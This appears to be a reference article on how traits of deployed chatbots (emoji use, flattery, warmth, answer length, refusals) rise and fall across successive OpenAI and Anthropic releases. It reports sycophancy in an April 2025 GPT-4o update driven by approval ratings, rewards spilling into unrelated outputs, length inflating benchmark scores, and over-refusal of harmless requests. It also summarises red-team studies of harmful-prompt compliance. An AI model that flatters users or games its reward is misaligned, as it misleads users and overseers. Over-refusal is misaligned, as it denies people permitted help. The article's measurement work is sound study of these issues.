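# Behavioral Flip-Flopping Across Successive Releases of Deployed Language Models

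## What counts as a reversal, and how a new release gets its behavior

Developers change language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude many times a year. Some changes add knowledge or skill, while others affect how the model answers, including how long its answers are, how much it flatters users and how readily it declines requests. Behavioral flip-flopping occurs when one release shifts such a trait in one direction and a later release shifts it back. A release is any change to what users of a named model receive, whether new weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a new standing instruction or a new setting.

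A reversal is a change in one direction followed by a change in the opposite direction on the same measure. A small example from early 2025 is emoji use in GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the January 29 version as "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", and on March 27 OpenAI announced another version with fewer emoji. By OpenAI's description, emoji use rose from the previous release to the January one, then fell in the March one.

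Showing a reversal takes at least three releases, because two yield only one difference, which has one sign. This rules out some well-known evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, but the study covered only those two dates. Kaplan also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had "reversed" by the second test. This is the everyday sense of the word, meaning that the balance crossed from one side to the other. Only a third test could show whether it crossed back.

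Suppose someone counts emoji per hundred answers in successive releases. Counts of 10, 14 and 19 show a trend; 10, 19 and 19 show a single step; and 10, 19 and 11 show a reversal. An oscillation is a run of reversals produced by a process in which each state leads to the next. For example, users complain about too many emoji, so the developer cuts them, then users find the answers cold, so the developer adds them back. Counts of 10, 19, 11, 18 and 10 aren't enough to identify an oscillation, because four unrelated decisions or chance could produce the same pattern.

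The emoji entries are announcements, and OpenAI published no counts with them. The nearest measurement comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit whose results now extend to models from 2026. They put 500 English prompts to several OpenAI chat models and to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each prompt, another AI model judged which of two answers used more emoji, the newer model's or GPT-4o's. Their score multiplies two quantities: the share of prompts on which the judge could pick a side, and the agreement beyond chance between "has more emoji" and "came from the newer model". Since they set chance agreement at one half, the product reduces to something simple:

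score = (prompts where the newer model has more − prompts where it has less) / all prompts

GPT-5 scored +0.08 on emoji use, GPT-5.1 scored −0.03 and GPT-5.3 scored +0.05, where zero is GPT-4o's level. None of the three 95% intervals includes zero. Emoji use therefore rose, fell and rose again, by small amounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI again promised fewer unnecessary emoji, with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).

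This series skips GPT-5.2 and the two GPT-4o releases of early 2025. These gaps can hide reversals, since a behavior that rises steadily across a few measured releases may have reversed any number of times between them. But they can't create a false reversal, because if the behavior rises and then falls across three measured releases, the full sequence must also reverse somewhere.

### Scoring refusals, length and flattery

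The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that a model declines to answer. Kaplan used 35 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and an AI judge labeled each reply as refusing or complying. With 35 requests, one changed label moves the rate by almost three percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely. It is measured on harmless prompts, often ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. A falling refusal rate is a loss of caution if the prompts are harmful but an improvement if they are harmless, so a claim that a model became stricter means little without knowing which prompts it declined.

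A judge with only two labels must assign a partial answer to one of them, so a change in refusal style can look like a change in strictness. For example, in September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to "safe completion", which is meant to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent.

Verbosity is the length of answers to a fixed set of prompts, in words or in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Counting length doesn't require a judge, but Findeis and colleagues have one pick the more verbose of two answers. This is a good way to find which model is more verbose, but a poor measure of how much more verbose it is. They compared an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with the public one, and the experimental version scored 0.97 on verbosity. That score means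 it was wordier on nearly every prompt, but its answers could have been a tenth longer or three times as long.

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is the hardest of the three to measure with one number. After withdrawing a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the problem went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Findeis and colleagues score several traits separately, including complimenting the user's question, agreeing more, and agreeing even when the user is wrong. A release that stopped complimenting users but still agreed with them as often would not have reversed an earlier rise in agreement, because compliments and agreement are separate measures.

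An AI judge makes mistakes on all of these. Kaplan handles this by comparing a model only with its own earlier versions, using the same judge, so that the judge's fixed biases cancel out. This works unless the judge can't detect any of the change. Because biases differ between judges, refusal rates from two studies that used different judges can't be combined to show a trend.

### Training a new release

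OpenAI's 2025 account also describes how the company makes a ChatGPT update. The order of the steps matters because changes in refusals, response length and sycophancy can arise at different steps.

A new release starts with a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model has no settled answer length or refusal policy; it continues whatever text it receives. Changing the base model can shift all three behaviors, but only indirectly, because later training then starts from a different model.

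The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate ideal answers to a set of prompts. OpenAI uses answers "written by humans or existing models". This stage can directly change all three behaviors. A model trained on longer answers learns to write longer ones, a model trained on refusals learns to decline, and a model trained on answers that open with praise learns to praise. Because some of the examples come from earlier models, a new release can also pick up their habits.

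The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals can be mechanical, such as checking whether a sum is correct. No such check exists for whether an answer is pleasant or helpful, so developers use human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring an answer out of ten, and people can do it thousands of times.

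Thousands of picks are still too few to score every answer that a model writes in training. So the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. It assigns each answer a number r, and the usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

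Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The reward model then scores answers in place of the people. Because it gives every answer a single number, it ranks all answers from worst to best and cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

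People's votes favor some of the behaviors discussed here over others. In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, Findeis and colleagues found that the more verbose answer won 16 more of every hundred comparisons than it lost. In the 7% of comparisons where the two answers differed in refusing, the refusing answer won about one time in eight. But in MultiPref, a dataset with votes from recruited experts and non-experts, the refusing answer won slightly more often than it lost. The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their voters, and these are correlations, so one shouldn't read too much into the contrast. Still, a developer who replaced one dataset with the other could unintentionally reverse the pressure on refusals.

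OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and gives them different weights. In a made-up example, one answer corrects a user's mistake and scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while another goes along with the mistake and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average, the correcting answer scores higher when approval has less than 40% of the weight, and the agreeable answer scores higher when it has more. Moving approval's weight from 35% to 45% and later back would produce a reversal in sycophancy, although neither signal had changed. The weights affect answer length and refusals in the same way.

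A signal can also affect behavior outside the setting it was designed for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing mentions of goblins to a reward for "Nerdy", a user-selectable personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, and a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

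### Instructions, routing and launch

A model's behavior can change after training even though its weights don't. The easiest way to change it is through the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. The system prompt can change all three behaviors. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt included an instruction to skip flattery. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) explains this addition as a response to OpenAI's sycophancy trouble a month earlier, which came too late to address with new training. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found a new instruction to give shorter answers. The new prompt also tells Claude to withhold specific diet numbers from users who show signs of disordered eating, and lets it decline to give one-word verdicts on contested questions.

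Anthropic's prompt changes affect only its apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they "do not apply to the Claude API", the interface programmers use to call the model directly. A researcher who tests through the API would therefore miss a change that every app user received.

Routing decides which model, or which mode of a model, answers a given message. According to 9to5Mac, the defining feature of GPT-5 at its August 2025 launch was automatic routing, which let ChatGPT answer quickly or reason more deeply depending on the request. That autumn OpenAI was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and in October it began sending some of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. A new routing rule can change length, tone and refusals in the affected conversations without any change to the underlying models. Even a switch between modes of the same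 model can change its behavior considerably. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on harmful medical advice and found that, when it reasoned before answering, its behavior hardly changed until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights showed a steady shift.

Developers run offline tests before any user sees the model, to decide whether to release a candidate rather than to change it. In early 2025 these tests did not cover the three behaviors equally. OpenAI had safety evaluations that could block a launch, and they were mostly aimed at malicious users, so they had a fair chance of catching a collapse in refusals of harmful requests. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. Staff also tried each candidate by hand, and some testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

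In the A/B test, a small group of users gets the candidate while the rest keep the old model, and the developer compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because this step selects between finished models, it can shift any of the three. If these users resemble the Arena voters, the test will tend to favor longer answers and fewer refusals. The developer can choose a model without knowing why users preferred it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that users tended to prefer the new version but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed.

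A developer can undo a launch. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old. OpenAI had intended it to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring detected more content flags. A full rollback is by definition a reversal, because it replaces the new model with the old one. It undoes every change that the new weights made, including changes nobody had complained about.

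### Fixed snapshots and names whose contents change

Tracking reversals requires knowing which model gave each answer. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights the developer keeps fixed. Other names stay the same while the model behind them changes. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes chat-latest as a name for the model currently used in ChatGPT, with a snapshot that OpenAI will regularly update. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name appeared on May 28, 2026, and the model behind it changed on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Someone who queried it every month from May to October would have tested four models under one name. Researchers can use such a name to follow what ChatGPT users get, but not to re-test an old release with better prompts.

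You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the latest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot.

A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not everything that affects its behavior. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word) can still change and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. The differences are not always minor. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares June and August runs of one pinned model and reports that one component of the measured bias halved while a related component stayed exactly the same. The model used its thinking mode on 59% of the June runs, compared with 100% under the later configuration.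 The paper recommends recording the date of every test along with the model's name, and keeping a few fixed prompts whose answers reveal when the model's behavior has changed.

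## Flattery, warmth and length across releases

Between March 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced more than a dozen changes to the tone or answer length of ChatGPT's everyday models. The table below lists them by date, with OpenAI's stated direction of change for warmth or flattery and for length. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and on the Model Release Notes, which share many entries. "No claim" means only that OpenAI announced no change of that kind.

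Instant models answer quickly and were the default for most conversations until the summer of 2026. Since then, Plus and Pro subscribers have used models called Sol, while free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, have used models called Luna.

| Date | Release | Warmth or flattery | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 27, 2025 | GPT-4o | No claim | Slightly shorter |
| Apr 25, 2025 | GPT-4o | No claim; OpenAI later admitted more flattery | No claim |
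| Apr 29, 2025 | GPT-4o, earlier version restored | Less flattery | No claim |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Less flattery | No claim |
| Soon after | GPT-5, new tone | Warmer | No claim |
| Nov 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer, more conversational | No claim |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Unchanged | No claim |
| Jan 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, new system prompt | More conversational | No claim |
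| Feb 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured | No claim |
| Mar 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less declarative | No claim |
| Mar 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers | No claim |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | No claim | Shorter |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural | Shorter |
| Jun 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" | No claim |
| Aug 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Plus and Pro only | Less agreement where it would not help | Shorter |
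| Oct 7, 2026 | GPT-6 | No claim | No claim |
| Oct 29, 2026 | GPT-6, mainly Free and Go | Less flattery | Shorter |

In all five announcements about length, OpenAI promised shorter answers. If all five were accurate and nothing else changed, ChatGPT's answers got shorter over nineteen months, with no reversal. But the announcements are also consistent with answers growing longer in between, which would explain why OpenAI kept promising to shorten them.

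OpenAI also reported reductions in flattery in April and August 2025 and in August and October 2026, but it never announced an increase. No company would advertise wordier or more flattering answers, so when length or flattery reverses, a list of announcements will usually include only the decrease. Changes in warmth are easier to follow because a company can present either direction as an improvement, calling a warmer model "more conversational" or a cooler one "more measured".

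### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has acknowledged one clear increase in flattery, but only after the update that caused it had reached users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save memories and at solving technical problems, and would be "more proactive" in conversation. It called the changes to the model's answers subtle and didn't mention praise or agreement. A week later, OpenAI admitted that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic and explained how this had happened.

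OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It didn't disclose what the primary signal measures. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

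Each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but the combination can still go wrong. Suppose that an answer correcting the user's mistake scores 0.10 more in total reward than an answer going along with it, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.06, so training still favors the correction. All three together put the correction 0.02 behind, so training starts to favor agreement. Testing the changes one at a time can't reveal this, because the flip occurs only in the combined model.

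The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests, including tests of behavior, generally looked good, and users who received the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing of this version. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and others felt that the behavior was slightly off but didn't name a fault. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results than to the impressions of these few testers, and later described this as "the wrong call".

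The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on these tests whether it helps people or flatters them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no independent check.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had the old model, the new one, the new one with a corrective prompt, and the old one again. A test run only on Monday morning would probably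 have underestimated the rise in flattery, because the corrective prompt was already in place.

OpenAI had given a simpler explanation a few days before its detailed one. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The two explanations are consistent, because a thumbs-up is short-term feedback that a user can give right after reading an answer, long before finding out whether the advice was any good. But neither post describes a training run without the new ratings, which would be needed to show how much of the shift they caused. OpenAI called its view an early assessment.

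OpenAI published no sycophancy score for the April model, so the size of the rise is unknown. The reversal is still the most certain one in the table, because the rollback undid the entire rise.

OpenAI also promised changes that are relevant to every later entry in the table. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about personality block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and announce even subtle updates. It planned to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts. It also wanted to offer several default personalities because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and, it said, "a single default can't capture every preference".

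### GPT-5 and the return of warmth

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and this time published sycophancy scores. The GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, compares it with the most recent GPT-4o. An offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw out a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, a 64% drop (lower is better). GPT-5's reasoning model did better than both. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real conversations during early A/B tests, and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. It called these figures preliminary, but they are similar to the offline result even though the two methods are quite different.

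OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o long before it released GPT-5 in August, and that rollback had already reversed the April rise in sycophancy. GPT-5 then brought sycophancy well below the level of the GPT-4o that people were using in the summer.

Some people online found GPT-5 stiff and robotic, and GPT-4o more personable and human, according to Surge AI, which hired people to compare the two models. OpenAI had removed all the older models from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5, so those who preferred GPT-4o couldn't simply switch back. Such complaints are poor evidence of how the average user felt, since people who liked GPT-5's tone had less reason to post, but OpenAI acted on them. Asianet Newsable, citing CNBC, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 felt "colder" and said the company had quietly made its tone "warmer". The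 Model Release Notes have no entry for this change, so a history based only on them would miss it.

OpenAI followed with GPT-5.1 on November 12, announcing it as smarter and more conversational. A month later, it wrote that the newly launched GPT-5.2 kept "the warmer, more conversational tone introduced in GPT-5.1 Instant". On this evidence, warmth fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5, rose with the new tone and with GPT-5.1, and stayed level in GPT-5.2. OpenAI and the users who complained describe this reversal in the same terms, but it wasn't measured, because OpenAI published no score for warmth with any of these notices.

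This reversal doesn't show that OpenAI also removed flattery in August and put it back in November, because a model can greet people kindly and still tell them that they are wrong. To find out, someone would have to run the August 2025 test on GPT-5.1 and its successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The nearest measurement in them comes from long simulated conversations, which OpenAI uses to check for emotional reliance on the model, among other things. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well there as GPT-5.3 Instant, but this result can't replace a sycophancy score because people can come to rely on a model that never flatters them.

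In early 2026, OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant twice in under three weeks. On January 22 it gave the model a new system prompt to make it "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. On February 10 it updated the model again and told users to expect answers that were "more measured and grounded in tone". Going by the notices, warmth seems to have risen and then fallen over three releases, counting the December launch.

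The January and February notices can also describe two steps in the same direction, since OpenAI promised in both a tone that suits the conversation better. A model could chat more freely about weekend plans after the January change and respond more calmly to a medical worry after the February one, and neither change would undo the other. The two changes probably didn't reach the same people, because OpenAI made the January change through the prompt that sets ChatGPT's default personality, while the February update also covered the API.

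Comparing answers to the same prompts from December, late January and mid-February would have settled the question. OpenAI published no such comparison with these notices, and in June it removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT. The reversal is therefore known only from OpenAI's announcements and remains doubtful.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving users more control over tone. In November 2025 it updated its presets, which included Friendly, Efficient and Professional, and in December it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Its announcements about tone mostly describe the default, and someone who had already set ChatGPT to be less warm may have noticed little change in January. As more people leave the default, complaints become less reliable evidence of what changed.

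### From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6

Several notices from 2026 describe changes in tone but not in warmth. On March 3, OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant would have fewer dead ends, fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". On March 16, it cut down on teasers, such as ending an answer with "If you want…" or "You'll never believe…". A model can lose caveats and teasers without becoming warmer or colder, so these changes neither continue nor undo the February one. Treating them all as changes in warmth would produce false reversals.

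Even caveats need more than one measure, because a simple count would mix needed caveats with needless ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with a scoring guide for each. The model scored four points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant on hedging when nobody could resolve the uncertainty. So the model OpenAI promoted for having fewer needless caveats was also better at giving needed ones, at least on health questions.

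The GPT-5.5 Instant update of June 24 is harder to classify. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, reported that OpenAI used the phrase "more fun" in a post on X. "Fun" suggests warmth, but the phrase isn't in the release note, which mostly lists improvements in identifying what the user wants, following complicated instructions and formatting answers with more restraint.

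One item in that note does bear on sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that when users push back on an answer, the model should adapt instead of repeating its original approach. This is an improvement if the user is right, but if the user is wrong it is the behavior that sycophancy tests are designed to detect. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a model for Plus and Pro subscribers that "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". Perhaps the June update had made ChatGPT too ready to give way and the August one corrected this, or perhaps the two updates dealt with different situations. Neither notice mentions a reversal, and it remains only a possibility without a test that counts how often each version backs down when users object to correct answers.

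In the August update, OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT's quick answers and its deeper reasoning to have the same tone, so that moving from one to the other wouldn't feel like switching to a different model. This is consistency within a release, not between releases, but it makes later comparisons easier because users are less likely to mistake a change of mode for a change of model.

GPT-6 reached paying users on October 7 and free users from the next day, with no announcement about warmth, flattery or length. Three weeks later OpenAI adjusted it, promising more concise responses and less "overly flattering language", according to a notice in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects software companies' announcements. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes, in a version with entries up to October 30, list another change for October 29 but not this one. The notice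 is still probably genuine, because Releasebot's entries for May, July and August match OpenAI's Model Release Notes almost word for word, and Releasebot recorded the October notice on the day it is dated.

The update applied to free users, Go subscribers and people who hadn't signed in. On Plus and Pro, it affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to once a subscriber reaches the GPT-6 message limit. These subscribers could get longer, more flattering answers in the morning, shorter and plainer ones after reaching the limit, and the longer ones again once it resets. ChatGPT would seem to flip-flop within a day without a new release. Free and paying users therefore need separate records after this update.

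A promise to reduce flattery implies that there was some, but not that it had increased. GPT-6 may have flattered free users more than GPT-5.6 Luna did, in which case the October update was a reversal. Or the level may have stayed the same, and OpenAI may have decided it was too high. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores from the same test for GPT-5.6 Luna and for GPT-6 before and after October 29.

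On the same day, according to Releasebot, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. This reversed its approach of September 2025, when it expanded the document's principles and examples for the default personality. Outsiders now have a less detailed description of OpenAI's intended tone to compare the models against, though the revision is not direct evidence of how the models behave.

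### Answer length as measured

OpenAI's two system cards report the average length of the models' answers on HealthBench. Unlike the announcements, the cards compare successive models on the same prompts. The table gives the averages in characters. HealthBench Professional is a companion test based on clinicians' work.

| Model | HealthBench, March 2026 card | HealthBench, May 2026 card | HealthBench Professional, May 2026 card |
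|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Not reported | 2,208 | 2,973 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,101 | 2,145 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2,140 | 1,724 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Not reported | 1,922 | 2,775 |

In the May figures for HealthBench, answers became slightly shorter from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, a fifth shorter with GPT-5.3, and then 11% longer with GPT-5.5. Answer lengths also fell and then rose on HealthBench Professional and two other HealthBench variants. Chance is unlikely to explain this. OpenAI doesn't report how much the lengths vary, but if individual answers had a standard deviation of 1,000 characters, an average over 5,000 answers would have a standard error of about 14 characters, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 20. GPT-5.5's answers were on average 198 characters longer than GPT-5.3's. Length is therefore a second measured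 reversal in ChatGPT's style, after emoji use.

On May 5, OpenAI promised "tighter, more direct answers" from GPT-5.5 Instant, but its system card of the same date reports longer answers than GPT-5.3's on all four health tests. These statements could both be true if answers to everyday questions became shorter while answers about health became longer. However, OpenAI again promised fewer overly long responses on May 28, which suggests that the May 5 version may have been too wordy in ordinary use as well.

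The March card complicates this history. In it, GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 2,140 characters, slightly more than GPT-5.2 Instant, but two months later OpenAI reported 1,724 for the same model. Either the test or the model could be responsible, because OpenAI had adopted a new implementation of HealthBench in the meantime and its cards use the latest version of each earlier model. GPT-5.2's average moved by only 2% under the same change of test, so it is more likely that GPT-5.3 Instant itself changed after February 26, the date of the version in the March card. The only update to it that OpenAI announced in that period was the removal of teasers on March 16. Cutting a closing offer does shorten an answer, but 400 characters is a lot for one offer. OpenAI may instead have run GPT-5.3 with different settings in the new test.

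If the model did change, the large drop in length came after GPT-5.3's launch but before GPT-5.5 replaced it, and OpenAI never announced it as a change in length. GPT-5.5 then lengthened the answers users had been getting. Release-day tests alone would suggest that it shortened them, because, leaving aside the change of test, they would have recorded about 2,100 characters for GPT-5.2, 2,140 for GPT-5.3 and 1,920 for GPT-5.5.

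Health tests like this one also give developers a reason to lengthen answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria in a scoring guide, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. To correct for this, OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 was 3.0 points before the adjustment and 1.8 after it, so two-fifths of the apparent improvement came from length. A company that selected models by the unadjusted score would be favoring longer answers even while promising shorter ones in its announcements.

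The evidence about length is weaker for the models after GPT-5.5 Instant. In its August post, OpenAI printed answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol to a question about cycling to the beach without getting soaked. The older model's first answer was about 180 words long, and the newer one's was about 70, plus a weather display. A company illustrating shorter answers will naturally pick a good example, so this one doesn't indicate how much shorter the average answer became. Follow-up questions persisted even in the shorter answer, which ends by offering to watch the forecast and asking whether the user wants this, although OpenAI had promised in May to reduce unnecessary ones.

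In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for the API and wrote that both generate fewer output tokens than their predecessors on demanding tasks. Their answers may not be shorter, though, because a model can also save tokens by reasoning more briefly before it answers.

Anthropic changed its prompts to discourage flattery in Claude Sonnet 4 and to encourage shorter answers in Claude Opus 4.7. These are single changes to different traits, so they don't amount to a reversal.

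## Refusal rates across releases

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 became known for refusing harmless requests. In a typical example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program, and Llama 2 declines to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals. Researchers have since put identical prompts to successive releases of several models, so changes in refusals are better measured than changes in warmth.

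The studies' results can't form a single series because their prompts differ. Some prompts ask for help with crimes, some ask for help with legitimate biology, and some only mention a religion or an ethnic group.

### Harmful requests and the decline of the stock refusal

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of four model families that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six experienced red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half of the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. Human raters scored the harm in each answer on a five-point scale. When they found no harm, they also marked whether the answer was a default refusal, meaning a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

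The table gives shares of all ratings, calculated from the study's counts. "Some harm" covers the four levels above "not at all harmful".

| Older and newer model | Default refusals, older | Default refusals, newer | Some harm, older | Some harm, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 62.8% | 0.4% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 2.1% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 54.9% |
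| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31.1% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 33.9% |

Default refusals almost disappeared from GPT and became rare in Claude, but increased in Alibaba's Qwen. In Ford and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o and both Qwen models gave default refusals far more often than the Claude model of the same generation. This contradicts their claim that Claude refused most often in both generations, which they use to explain its low harm scores.

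One weakness of the design is that different people rated the two generations. Seventeen rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and the second group didn't rate any of the older answers. If the second group had a narrower idea of a generic refusal, the count of generic refusals would fall even if the models hadn't changed. But the same two groups recorded an increase for Qwen, so this can't be the whole explanation, and a drop from 63% to 0.4% is too large to blame on the raters.

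In 73% of their ratings of GPT-5, raters found no harm in the answer and did not mark it as a default refusal. Such an answer could be a harmless reply to the request, a safer alternative, or a refusal that gave reasons, so the 73% figure does not establish that GPT-5 went along with the requests GPT-4o had refused.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) examines how models word their refusals. The study gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories, and an AI judge labeled whether each model complied, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the reply. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while later OpenAI models tended to call the request wrong and point the user to something else. GPT-5 was among the models tested, and none of them complied, fully or in part, with more than 38% of the prompts. GPT-5's near-zero rate of default refusals therefore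 mostly reflects a change in how it declines, which fits the safe-completion style OpenAI adopted in 2025.

The change did reduce safety somewhat. Ford and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o had an 83% chance of giving a default refusal to a typical prompt with an image, compared with 40% for a text-only one. After GPT-5 dropped the default refusals, the share of ratings indicating some harm rose from 9% to 27% on image prompts and fell slightly, from 30% to 26%, on text-only prompts. Default refusals had apparently made GPT-4o safer mainly on image prompts.

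Apologies also became less common. Li and colleagues followed OpenAI's models from GPT-4o through GPT-5 to GPT-5.3, and Anthropic's from Claude Opus 3 through Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.6. The early 2024 models apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. Chance can't explain a change of this size, because when the researchers collected answers from 13 of the models again, using a partly different set of prompts, feature rates differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

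The two companies' models refused in different styles before reaching this point. Claude Opus 3 was already telling users that their requests were wrong, while GPT-4o mostly just apologized. A program that counts refusals by looking for "I'm sorry" would have recorded a steep drop at both companies, even if the models had kept declining the same requests.

### Unnecessary refusals in GPT-5.2

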